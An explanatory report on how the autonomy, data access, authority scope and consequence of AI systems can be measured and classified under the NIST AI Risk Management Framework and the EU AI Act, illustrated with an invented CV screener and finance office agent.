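# Measuring the autonomy, data access and authority of AI systems under the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and the EU AI Act

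## Autonomy, data access and authority, and what it takes to measure them

Organizations that run AI systems, and the regulators who oversee them, classify those systems so that the ones that could do the most harm get the most scrutiny. When software only answered questions, it was usually enough to know what people did with the answers. Many AI systems now also edit files, send messages and pay bills, so people want to measure how much a system does on its own, what data it can access and which actions it is allowed to take.

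The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), defines an AI system as a machine-based system that produces predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives and operates "with varying levels of autonomy". The definition includes no scale for those levels. An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. Each use of a tool, such as editing a file or sending an email, is a tool call. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, surveyed how researchers evaluate agents and found no standard definition of "agent". OpenAI stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently, while Anthropic stresses that a language model directs its own process and use of tools. Because definitions differ, two auditors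 could count different numbers of agents in the same company.

The EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation, is legally binding, and companies that sell or use AI systems in the European Union face fines if they don't comply. Its strictest requirements short of a ban apply to "high-risk" systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose.

The NIST framework is voluntary guidance for organizations of any size or sector, and it lets them choose their own measurements. NIST (2026) released a draft successor, SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment on December 9.

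"SI" stands for Super Intelligence, the name that US federal agencies have used for all AI since an executive order of September 29, 2026. The attorney Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order relies on the existing statutory definition of AI, so the new name covers the same systems and does not change the law. In the technology industry, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, but the federal term can refer to ordinary software. The OCC (2026), a US bank regulator, applies it to the tools banks use to decide on credit, process payments and detect fraud. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both "SI" and "AI" still in use on agencies' websites.

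### Two invented systems

Two systems, both invented for illustration, make the differences between the methods of classification easier to see.

The **screener** ranks 2,000 job applications a month for an employer. It reads one database and cannot change anything in it. A recruiter decides what happens to each applicant.

The **office agent** works for a finance manager. It reads and writes the manager's mailbox and 120,000 shared files, pays invoices of up to €5,000, and runs overnight without anyone's approval.

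### Four properties that can vary separately

**Autonomy** is the extent to which a system acts without a person deciding or approving each step. Suppose the finance manager starts to approve every payment before it goes out. The agent keeps the same files and may pay the same invoices up to the same amount, but its autonomy has fallen. (One could also file the new rule under authority, as a limit on what the agent may do alone. The line stays clean if authority covers what the agent may do at all, and autonomy covers who has to agree first.)

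**Data access breadth** is how much data an AI system can read or change, how sensitive that data is, and how many systems hold it. If the employer gave the screener a second database, of old job adverts, its breadth would grow but little else about it would change.

**Authority scope** is the set of actions that a system's owners permit it to take, including any limits on those actions. Permission to book meeting rooms through the manager's mailbox would widen the office agent's authority without giving it access to new data, and a mistake would only leave someone without a room.

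**Consequence** is how much harm a wrong action could do, to how many people, and whether anyone can undo it. If the screener's ranking software were used to pick contestants for a staff quiz, with the same kind of data access, permissions and supervision, its errors would hardly matter.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, draws a similar distinction in different terms. It treats autonomy as a choice developers make about how far an agent works without its user. In one of its examples, an agent whose only tool is a calculator works through sums all day unsupervised. That agent has high autonomy but almost no power to affect anything. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has more power and less autonomy.

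*Toward Adaptive Categories* (Engin and Hand, 2025) uses a banking example to separate autonomy from decision authority. An algorithm can scan transactions without supervision and either pass the suspicious ones to a human reviewer or decline them itself. The scanning is equally autonomous in both cases, but an algorithm that declines payments needs stronger safeguards. More broadly, the paper argues that a single label such as "high-risk" merges concerns that different people have for different reasons, and that a system can drift along one dimension without changing its label. Engin and Hand accept that decision-makers need categories but want them to rest on separate measurements. They also concede that the dimensions often change together in practice, though they can be separated in theory. If the screener's second database had held medical records instead of job adverts, both breadth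 and consequence would have risen.

A scoring scheme can mix impact with autonomy even when it is designed to score them separately. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes scoring an agent's impact from 1 to 10 and its autonomy from 1 to 5. An impact of 5 describes an agent whose recommendations go to a human decision-maker with real authority. An impact of 10 describes direct write access to a trading system or credit engine "with no human-in-the-loop confirmation", but that last condition describes the agent's autonomy. If a bank adds a confirmation step, the agent no longer fits the description for a 10, even though it can still place trades just as large.

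Published definitions of autonomy also differ in ways that would change a rating. Lassiter and Bent describe autonomy as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance, whereas *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines it as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. A very capable agent that has to ask before every action rates high on the first definition and low on the second. In that paper, a user may also be another AI agent. If a second agent approves everything the first one does, the first counts as closely supervised, even though no person has reviewed its actions. If only people's decisions count, the same agent rates near the top of the autonomy scale.

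Consequence needs to be separated from risk, which NIST defines as a composite of how likely an event is and how bad it would be. Consequence is only how bad it would be. An approval step mostly affects likelihood, because it gives someone the chance to stop a wrong payment but doesn't make the payment smaller.

Consequence has several parts, and the same permission can score high on one and low on another. *SoK* (2025), a survey of security research on agents built on language models, splits the risk of granting a permission into the confidentiality of the data, the irreversibility of the operation and how far its effects could spread. A read-only operation scores low on irreversibility because it changes nothing, but it scores high on confidentiality if it reads personal data, as the screener does.

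### Capability, authority and three kinds of access

Capability is what a system can do when tested, whether or not its owners permit it to do that in use. The model inside the office agent could presumably fill in a payment form for €50,000 as easily as one for €5,000, but the agent is only authorised to pay up to €5,000. Authority can also exceed capability, for example if the agent is allowed to pay invoices in foreign currencies but often misreads the exchange rate. Finding that problem would require testing the agent, because a list of its permissions would not show it.

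Capability tests reveal little about autonomy. Most evaluations of agents measure how many tasks an agent completes. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* points out that developers can hold an agent's model, tools and environment constant and still vary how often it stops to consult someone. They can keep a capable agent under close supervision or let a limited one work alone on simple, well-defined tasks.

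A system's actual authority may also differ from its formal authority. Engin and Hand give the example of clinical software that hospitals introduce as advisory. If clinicians come to trust it so much that they rarely override it, the software in effect makes the decisions, under accountability rules written for an adviser. The screener could gain authority in the same way without any change to its code. A recruiter who has time to open only 200 of the month's 2,000 applications will start at the top of the ranking, so the ranking alone rules out the other 1,800 applicants.

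Access needs a similar separation, into three kinds:

- *Granted access* is what the owners meant the system to have.
- *Reachable access* is what it can in fact get to.
- *Used access* is what it touches in operation.

Suppose the finance manager wanted the office agent to work in one folder of invoices, but the shared drive's settings let it open all 120,000 files. Its granted access is the folder, its reachable access is the whole drive, and its used access might be a few hundred files a month. Access to the mailbox extends the agent's reach further. Many online services let people reset a password by email, so an agent that can read those emails may be able to get into accounts that nobody thought of connecting to it.

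Used access is always a subset of reachable access, so it gives only a minimum. An agent may still be able to delete data even if a year of logs shows no deletions. Granted access can be narrower than reachable access, as with the folder, or wider, if somebody approved a connection that never worked. Published schemes do not always measure the kind of access a reader might assume. *Recursive Governance*, for instance, measures something close to granted access, because it counts the tools in an agent's declared toolset, grouped by severity, and leaves out how often the agent calls them. Two agents with the same declared tools therefore score the same, even if one never uses its most dangerous tool and the other uses it every hour.

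### Proxies, reliability and validity

Assessors can look up some of these things directly, such as a payment limit on a settings page. They cannot look up a system's autonomy or the harm that its future mistakes will do, so they use a proxy, something observable that they measure in place of something they cannot observe. For example, doctors use body mass index as a proxy for body fat because height and weight are easier to measure.

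A proxy must be reliable, meaning that repeated or independent measurements agree, and valid, meaning that it measures what people take it to measure. Body mass index is reliable, since two nurses with the same scales will get nearly the same figure. It is less valid, because it can classify a muscular athlete as overweight. Although reliability does not guarantee validity, a proxy must be fairly reliable to be valid. If two assessors rate the same agent's autonomy 2 and 5 out of 5, at least one of them is wrong.

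Even a good measure of autonomy would not determine how much autonomy is too much, because choosing a cut-off is a separate task. Engin and Hand give the example of body mass index, where thresholds of 25 and 30 turn a continuous number into the categories "overweight" and "obese". People set those thresholds and can change them.

Any two people given the same list of an agent's tools will count the same number, but that number is a poor measure of what the agent can do. An agent with one tool that runs arbitrary code can do far more than an agent with twenty tools that each look up a different timetable. A developer who wants a lower rating can also easily reduce the count by merging ten tools into one, without reducing the agent's powers.

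NIST wrote in 2023 that there was no consensus on robust and verifiable ways to measure AI risk, and that the measures organizations used could be too simple, open to gaming or shaped by factors unrelated to the harm. It also warned that being unable to measure a system's risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low.

The table lists the observable candidates that come up most often, with the places where an assessor could find them.

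| What an assessor can observe | What it may stand in for | Where to look | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval steps | Autonomy | Design documents for the plan, code for whether the system enforces it, logs for how people responded | People may approve everything unread |
| Running time without a person | Autonomy | Logs | A long run may consist of harmless steps |
| Number of tools | Authority scope | Design documents, code | One general tool can outdo many narrow ones |
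| Read or write rights | Data access breadth, authority scope | Permission settings | Rights in one system may open another |
| Sensitivity of records | Data access breadth, consequence | Design documents for the types of data, permission settings for which stores are open | Sensitive files may carry no label |
| Spending limits | Authority scope, consequence | Permission settings, code | A limit on each payment does not cap the total |
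| Reversibility | Consequence | Design documents and code for undo functions, logs for actual reversals | Nobody may notice the error in time |

The office agent's spending limit illustrates the last column. It applies to each invoice, so thirty wrong payments in one night could total €150,000.

The four places to look also differ in what they can establish. Design documents record what the designers intended. Inspecting code takes little effort and doesn't require running the agent, but *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that it misses how user and agent interact, which logs of their exchanges capture. But logs exist only once a system is running, and many systems have to be classified before then. NIST cautions that measurements taken early in a system's life may differ from later ones, and that laboratory results may not carry over to real use.

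Some designers try to make ratings more reliable by tying each score to a description that an assessor can check. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) has twelve dimensions, most of which correspond to something in the table. For autonomy, the lowest level has a person in the loop for every action, the middle level has an agent that acts while a person can intervene, and the highest level is full operation with no real-time oversight. System reach runs from a single internal system to third-party systems, and data sensitivity runs from public data to regulated or "crown-jewel" data. These descriptions probably help, but assessors can still disagree about how to apply them. At two in the morning, the finance manager could switch off the office agent but is asleep. One assessor will decide that a person can intervene, and another that there is no real-time oversight.

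The office agent ranks above the screener in most rows of the table. It works all night without approvals, can write data as well as read it, and spends money. It is harder to say which system handles more sensitive data, since job applications contain home addresses and work histories, and a finance manager's mailbox may well contain salaries. The screener's mistakes could be harder to reverse. The company can restore a damaged file from a backup and ask a supplier to return a mistaken payment, but a good applicant whom the screener ranked 1,900th will probably never learn why they weren't invited, and somebody else may have the job by the time anyone checks the ranking.

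## The EU AI Act sets the risk class by intended purpose

Under the EU AI Act, the screener is a high-risk system, even though it can read only one database and a recruiter decides what happens to each applicant. The office agent pays invoices overnight without anyone's approval, yet it may not be high-risk.

The EU AI Act sets a system's risk class by its *intended purpose*, which Article 3(12) defines as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of that use. The provider is the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organization that uses it. An assessor finds the intended purpose in the provider's instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documents. The intended purpose excludes "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which covers uses that the provider did not intend but could reasonably have foreseen.

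Much of the detail on how to apply the test comes from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means. But Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, expects national authorities to start from the Commission's reading, so a company that departs from it will need to document its reasons. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July, according to the law firm Arendt. The Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026 but does not appear to have adopted one as of early December, so the details could still change.

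### The case for classifying by use

The harm an AI system can do depends heavily on what its output is used to decide. The European Commission points out that hiring is the main way into the labour market, so a hiring decision can shape someone's career and income. It also notes an imbalance of power, because recruiters hold a great deal of information about the candidates, the job and the market. The screener's tools and permissions are about as limited as an AI system's can be, so an assessor who looked only at those would miss this potential for harm.

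Classifying by intended purpose also lets a provider work out the class before it sells the system. It needs to know by then because a high-risk system must meet the Act's requirements when it goes on sale. At that point the provider knows what it is selling the product for, but nobody has connected it to a customer's files or decided how often it should stop for approval. If the class depended on autonomy or access, two customers could configure the same office agent differently and end up in different classes, and the provider would not know which rules to build for.

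Classifying by use also stops providers from lowering a system's risk class by adding a token approval step. If human approval lowered the class, the screener's provider could add an "approve" button under each ranking and qualify, even if recruiters pressed the button without reading anything. The European Commission rules this out. Human involvement "has no effect on the classification" because it cannot change what a system is for. The Act covers human oversight separately in Article 14, as a requirement for high-risk systems.

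### The definition and the product route

The test starts with whether the software is an AI system. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that uses inference to turn its inputs into outputs, which can be predictions, recommendations, decisions or content such as text. Like NIST's definition, it mentions "varying levels of autonomy" without giving a scale. The screener and the office agent both meet the definition, but plenty of automated software does not. A script that rejects every application without a phone number would probably not qualify, because a person wrote the whole rule and the script infers nothing.

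An AI system can be high-risk by either of two routes. The product route, in Article 6(1), is for AI in goods that come under the EU product laws in Annex I. A system is high-risk by this route if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment, a check by an outside body before sale. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview page, gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example of a safety component.

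In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act and changed the meaning of "safety component". A component now counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency, user assistance or quality control does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, software that schedules a building's lifts to shorten waiting times is meant for convenience, but on the product route it would still be a safety component if a fault in it could close the doors on someone.

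The same regulation removed machinery from the products to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

Neither the screener nor the office agent is part of a regulated product, so their class depends on the second route.

### The eight areas of Annex III

Article 6(2) makes a system high-risk if its intended purpose includes one of the uses in Annex III. The annex groups these uses into eight areas.

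| Area | Examples of listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance, recognising emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic or in water, gas, heating and electricity supply |
| Education and vocational training | Deciding on admissions, evaluating what students have learned |
| Employment | Recruiting, deciding on promotion or dismissal |
| Essential services and benefits | Checking eligibility for public benefits, scoring people's credit |
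| Law enforcement | Evaluating the reliability of evidence, polygraphs |
| Migration, asylum and border control | Helping officials examine asylum and visa applications |
| Justice and democratic processes | Assisting judges, influencing the outcome of elections |

A system can work in one of these areas without being high-risk, because the list of high-risk uses is exhaustive, although the Commission can amend it under Article 7. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that flags discriminatory wording in job adverts. It relates to employment but does not recruit or select anybody, so it is not high-risk. A tool that helps candidates tailor their CVs to a vacancy is not high-risk either. It may affect who gets the job, but the candidate controls it and the employer never sees its recommendations.

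Some boundaries depend on whom the system assesses. Software that scores people's credit is high-risk, but software that scores companies from their balance sheets is not. The draft is less clear about the smallest firms. One paragraph counts sole traders as natural persons, but according to the example beneath it, scoring the owner of an unincorporated business does not evaluate a natural person if the system uses only business data. When someone trades under their own name, their business debts may also be their personal debts.

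A recruitment system can be on the list without making the hiring decision. The European Commission considers it enough that the system "appreciably influences" the process, for example by producing a shortlist or ranking some applicants above others.

### Four exemptions and the profiling rule

Even if a system has a use on the Annex III list, its provider can take it out of the high-risk class by showing that it meets one of four conditions in Article 6(3):

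- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting documents into another format or detecting duplicates.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the wording of a finished text.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, such as a teacher's inconsistent grading, and does not replace or influence the completed assessment without proper human review.
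- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing files or looking up the relevant law.

All four conditions are meant for systems that do not materially influence the decision. The European Commission reads them narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. But a system has to meet only one of them, and the provider does not also have to show that it poses no significant risk. According to the draft, some risks might remain.

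A system can lose the exemption through a small change to its task. In border control, a system that files visa documents into fixed folders such as "travel itinerary" could be exempt. If it also labelled documents as more or less useful, it would be doing part of the assessment and would no longer qualify. In recruitment, a tool that writes job descriptions is exempt if a recruiter has already set the tasks, skills and qualifications. If the tool chooses the qualifications itself, it is high-risk, because the qualifications affect who has a chance of getting the job.

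Human involvement can matter at this stage, but only as evidence of the system's task. If a recruiter has written a rejection letter and the software corrects its grammar, the recruiter's earlier work helps to show that the software is improving a completed result. Human review after software has ranked the applicants does not help to show this, because the ranking has already shaped what the reviewer sees.

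A system that meets one of the four conditions still loses its exemption if it profiles people. Profiling, a term from EU data protection law, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, health, reliability or behaviour. Grouping people by age or height does not necessarily count, because profiling involves some prediction or judgement. The European Commission gives two examples of tools that look for inconsistencies in an employer's hiring. One analyses anonymised records of past decisions and is exempt. The other is high-risk because it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who held the interviews, even though it does not profile the applicants. The exemptions therefore probably apply mainly to tools that handle documents, and rarely to tools that judge people.

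### How authorities can check the provider's answer

The provider decides for itself whether an exemption applies. According to the European Commission, before the system goes on sale the provider must document the system's purpose, its listed use, the exemption that applies and why the system does no profiling. It must also register the system in an EU database. The EU's 2026 amendments simplified registration but kept it mandatory. National market surveillance authorities can ask to see the assessment, order a provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and penalise a provider that misclassified a system to avoid those rules.

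These powers matter because classification by purpose has a loophole. A provider that cannot lower its system's class by adding a nominal reviewer may try to do so by describing the system carefully, for instance by calling a ranking "sorting". The European Commission looks at function, so an analysis of job applications counts as filtering if it influences who reaches the next stage. This rule is sensible, but somebody has to apply it. Authorities have a list of the systems whose providers rely on an exemption. If a provider concludes that its system has no listed use, this registration duty does not apply, and perhaps no authority will ever examine that conclusion.

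A provider could also try to split a high-risk system into harmless-looking parts. The draft therefore treats several AI systems as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision in an individual case. The same applies to agents that work together through linked actions. For example, one agent might convert CVs into a standard format, a second compare them with the job description and a third sort the results. The first might be exempt on its own, but the three together rank applicants, so the whole chain is high-risk.

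An agent at the edge of such a chain is harder to classify. If the screener passed its top 200 names to the office agent, which then emailed the invitations, the office agent would not influence who was on the list. One paragraph of the European Commission's draft guidelines keeps the exemption open to procedural functions that are genuinely separable from the high-risk system. Another withholds it from any system in "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", which, read literally, would include the office agent. The Commission will need to reconcile the two paragraphs in the final guidelines.

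### Classifying the screener

The screener closely matches the European Commission's first example of a high-risk recruitment system, a tool that compares CVs with job descriptions and ranks the candidates. Recruiters may override that tool, but its rankings are a primary input to their decisions.

None of the exemptions applies to the screener. Ranking applicants requires a judgement about each one, so it is more than a narrow procedural task. No recruiter has assessed the applicants beforehand, so there is no completed human work to improve or to check for patterns. The screener's work is also more than preparation, because it evaluates specific people. Even if one of the exemptions did apply, the screener would not be exempt, because it uses personal data to predict how well people will suit a job, which is profiling.

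The screener's provider could change its risk class by changing its task. The Commission exempts a system that extracts information from CVs and organises it in a database for recruiters to search. Such a system would need to write data as well as read it, so it would have broader access than the screener but a lower risk class.

### Classifying the office agent

Annex III does not mention invoices, correspondence or file management. If the provider sells the office agent as an assistant for finance departments, clearly rules out uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and keeps to those limits in its advertising, the agent is not high-risk. Its class under Annex III would be the same whether its payment limit was €5,000 or €5 million, and whether it ran all night or stopped for approval at every step.

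If the provider advertises the same agent as able to do any office task, paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft applies. When a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk. This is particularly so where the system's capabilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable. An agent that can read a mailbox full of CVs can presumably rank them, so the version marketed for any office task would be high-risk.

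A disclaimer in the terms of service does not necessarily change an AI system's intended purpose. If the terms prohibit use in hiring but a demonstration video shows the agent picking the best CVs from an inbox, the video counts as evidence that the agent is intended for hiring. Under the draft, limits on use should be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials.

Paragraph 12 can be reconciled with the definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse if the provider's own statements determine which uses are intended. That definition places some foreseeable uses outside the intended purpose. On this reading, a foreseeable use is misuse if the provider clearly and consistently excludes it, but it is part of the intended purpose when the provider says nothing about it and sells the agent for everything.

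The agent could also do some recruitment work without becoming high-risk. The Commission exempts a system that schedules interviews by comparing calendars and sending reminders, because it has no part in choosing the candidates. The office agent could do the same through the manager's mailbox. A provider could advertise that function if it kept the agent away from assessing applicants, even though the agent would still be technically able to assess them.

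### Whether a general-purpose agent has a purpose

One objection to classifying systems by intended purpose is that it worked when each product did one job, but general-purpose agents do many. The user of an agent with a mailbox, a file store and a web browser gives it a new purpose with every instruction. In one morning, the agent might summarise a contract, rank applicants for an internship and order printer paper. A risk class that the provider fixed before sale therefore reflects how the agent was marketed, which may have little to do with the work it actually does.

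Paragraph 12 partly addresses this. A provider cannot argue that its agent has no high-risk use because it has no particular purpose. A provider that wants to sell an agent for every kind of work must accept that this includes hiring and credit scoring, and build the agent to the standard those uses require. Otherwise, it must explicitly exclude those uses and give up that part of the market. This puts the burden on the company that profits from the broad claim, and tells customers what the agent is not for.

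The reply is weaker if providers take the second option. Two agents with the same model, tools and access to 120,000 files could fall into different risk classes because one provider worded its website more carefully. The rule can also be too broad. If a company bought a generally marketed agent only to draft emails, the agent's provider would still have to meet the high-risk requirements.

Paragraph 12 also adds nothing to the Annex III list. However broadly the provider markets the office agent, the worst things it could plausibly do, such as making a night's worth of wrong payments or deleting shared files, are not listed uses. A defender of the Act could answer that its high-risk rules exist to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. A company that loses €150,000 chose to use the agent and could have set tighter limits, whereas a job applicant has no say in whether an employer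 uses a screener. This answer is fair for the payments but weaker for the mailbox, because if the agent forwards salary details to the wrong address, it harms employees who had no say either. Data protection law may cover that case, but the agent's class under the AI Act would not reflect the danger.

Under Article 25(1), a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations. If the agent's provider has excluded hiring and the finance manager decides to run all future job applications through the agent, that would look like a change of purpose. A single request to rank forty CVs is less clearly one. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle the point. Until then, a manager might not realise that a one-line instruction could make the employer the provider of a high-risk system.

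### When the rules start to apply

The high-risk duties do not yet apply under any of these classifications. In Regulation 2026/1744, the European Union postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which Annex I covers.

The reasons it gives are delays in setting up national authorities and in producing technical standards. The standards matter because the law presumes that a provider that follows them complies with the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. A provider can already work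 out that its system is high-risk, but most of the standards for making it comply are not yet available.

Systems already on the market get further relief. The amending regulation has moved the cut-off for them to the new dates, from the 2 August 2026 date given in the May draft of the guidelines. If the screener's provider sells its first copy before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. For systems intended for public authorities, this relief ends on 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore still be using an unchanged screener in 2035 with none of the Act's high-risk duties, while a city council with a similar system would have had to comply by August 2030.

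## Where the EU AI Act counts autonomy, data and tools

The intended-purpose test gives the office agent the same risk class whether it stops for approval at every step or runs all night. But autonomy, data and tools do count in the Act's criteria for adding new uses to the high-risk list, in its duties for high-risk systems, and in its separate rules for the large models that many agents run on. Very few of these provisions include a number, and none includes a scale of autonomy.

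### The criteria for extending the high-risk list

Article 7 lets the European Commission add uses to Annex III if they meet two conditions. A new use must fall within one of the annex's eight areas, and its risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must be at least as great as that of the uses already on the list. To judge the second condition, the Commission has to consider eleven criteria, lettered (a) to (k) in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the July 2026 changes marked. Four of them correspond to properties that an assessor of agents would want to measure:

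- (c) the nature and amount of the data that the system processes and uses, especially sensitive categories such as health data
- (d) how far the system acts autonomously, and whether a person can override a decision or recommendation that may cause harm
- (f) the potential extent of the harm, including its intensity and whether it could affect many people
- (i) how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome

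The other seven include how widely people use the system, whether it has already caused harm, and whether the people affected can opt out. The July amendments did not change Article 7.

The criteria have no weights, so the Commission has to make a judgement. The screener rates low on autonomy because it only recommends and a recruiter can overrule it. It rates high on several other criteria because it affects 2,000 people a month, who cannot opt out if they want the job.

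A recruiter's power to overrule the software counts under criterion (d), but it does not change the risk class of an individual screening system. When the Commission considers a new use, it can ask whether people normally have a real chance to override systems of that kind.

Criterion (c) refers to data that a system "processed and used", which is closer to used access than to reachable access. If the office agent can open 120,000 files but opens a few hundred a month, an official who followed the wording closely would count the few hundred. No criterion covers authority scope, so the Commission has no specific instruction to consider whether a system can delete records or make payments, except as part of the harm it might do.

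The reversibility criterion probably does little to distinguish between the uses the Commission considers. Under it, outcomes with an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as easily reversible. Those are the only harms that matter for the second condition, so the outcomes of nearly every use will count as not easily reversible.

The Commission could not use Article 7 to add the office agent's payments to the list, however badly they rated on these criteria, because paying invoices does not fall within any of the eight areas. The European Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act itself. Either can also block the Commission's additions by objecting within three months, or within six if one of them extends the period. Any addition may be some time away, since artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* gives 2 December 2027 as the date when the article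 takes effect for Annex III systems.

### Oversight in proportion to autonomy

Article 14 applies to systems already classified as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, and the oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

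The article also describes what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They need to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. They should remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Under Article 26, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

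For the screener, most of this concerns interpretation. A recruiter needs to know what the ranking reflects and have a practical way to look further down it. If the office agent were high-risk because its provider marketed it for any office task, people would need more control over its actions. A safe halt might mean never stopping between sending a payment and recording it, because the next run could otherwise pay the same invoice twice. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the agent during its overnight run, but it does not explicitly require anyone to be awake.

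Under the Act, the oversight a system needs depends partly on its "level of autonomy", but the Act does not define any levels. For an agent with a €5,000 payment limit, one provider might require an approval step, while another might decide that a daily summary is enough. An authority could argue that the daily summary was inadequate, but it could not cite a defined level that the provider had misapplied.

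The only number in the article applies to systems that identify people at a distance by their biometric data, for example by comparing faces on camera footage with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. The number depends on what the system is for and doesn't change with how autonomous it is.

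### Duties that produce records

The Act's main article on data, Article 10, covers the data developers use to train and test a system. These data sets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The screener's provider would have to check whether its training data came mostly from past applicants of one sex. That check matters for the quality of the ranking but is unrelated to data access breadth, so an agent that can open every file in a company could satisfy Article 10 as easily as one that can open a single folder.

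Annex VIII comes a little closer, because it requires a provider that registers a high-risk system in the EU database to include a "basic and concise description" of the information the system uses. For the screener, "CVs and application forms" might be enough. The provider would not have to state how many records the system can reach or whether it can change them.

Logs are more promising as a source of measurements. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to finding risks, detecting substantial changes to the system, and monitoring it in use. Providers and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. In that time the screener would rank about 12,000 applications. If its logs also recorded which applications the recruiter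 opened and which applicants the recruiter invited, an assessor could calculate how often the recruiter departed from the ranking and estimate how much of the decision the software was making.

Article 12 prescribes the contents of logs only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified it. For other high-risk systems, the provider decides which events are relevant. An agent's provider could reasonably conclude that every tool call is relevant, but the article does not mention them.

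The Act has stricter requirements for accuracy. Under Article 9, providers must test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance, and under Article 15 they must declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use. The Commission is also supposed to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness. The buyer should therefore receive an accuracy figure for the screener's rankings, but the provider has no matching duty to publish a figure for the screener's autonomy or access.

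### General-purpose models and the compute threshold

Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models. A model is the trained component that generates text or other output, and a system is the product that someone builds around it. The office agent, for example, is a system that contains a language model, a connection to the mailbox and a payment tool. The rules on models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Parliament, while the high-risk duties do not yet apply.

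The strictest of these rules apply to models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if suitable technical tools and benchmarks show that it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is one calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Ten thousand chips, each performing a million billion operations per second, would exceed that total in less than twelve days.

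A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the model stays in the class if the Commission rejects the argument. The provider of a model in the class must evaluate it, including with adversarial tests, in which people deliberately try to make it misbehave. The provider must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering.

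Training compute is a proxy for capability. The measurement is fairly reliable, because a provider can estimate compute from the number of chips and how long they ran, and an official with the same records should get a similar figure. Its validity as a measure of capability is more doubtful. The people who drafted the safety rules in the EU's code of practice for these models wrote on artificialintelligenceact.eu that the threshold may have been appropriate when the Act passed and only a handful of models exceeded it, but that this might soon change. They had assumed while drafting that the systemic-risk duties would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. The Commission can change the threshold through delegated acts.

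Compute would be a much worse proxy for autonomy or authority. In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) compared how eleven regulatory and policy frameworks define agentic AI, meaning AI that pursues goals over many steps by using tools. Criticising the G7's principles for advanced AI, they point out that a very large model has no agency if people use it only to generate text, while a smaller, older model that runs in a loop with write access to a database has a lot.

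A model's class also does not carry over to the system built around it. Suppose the office agent runs on a model above the threshold, and the screener runs on a small model trained with little compute. The office agent's model would then fall in the strictest class for models, but the agent itself, if sold only for finance work, would not be high-risk. The screener would be high-risk, but its model would not count as posing a systemic risk.

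### A model's autonomy and tools in Annex XIII

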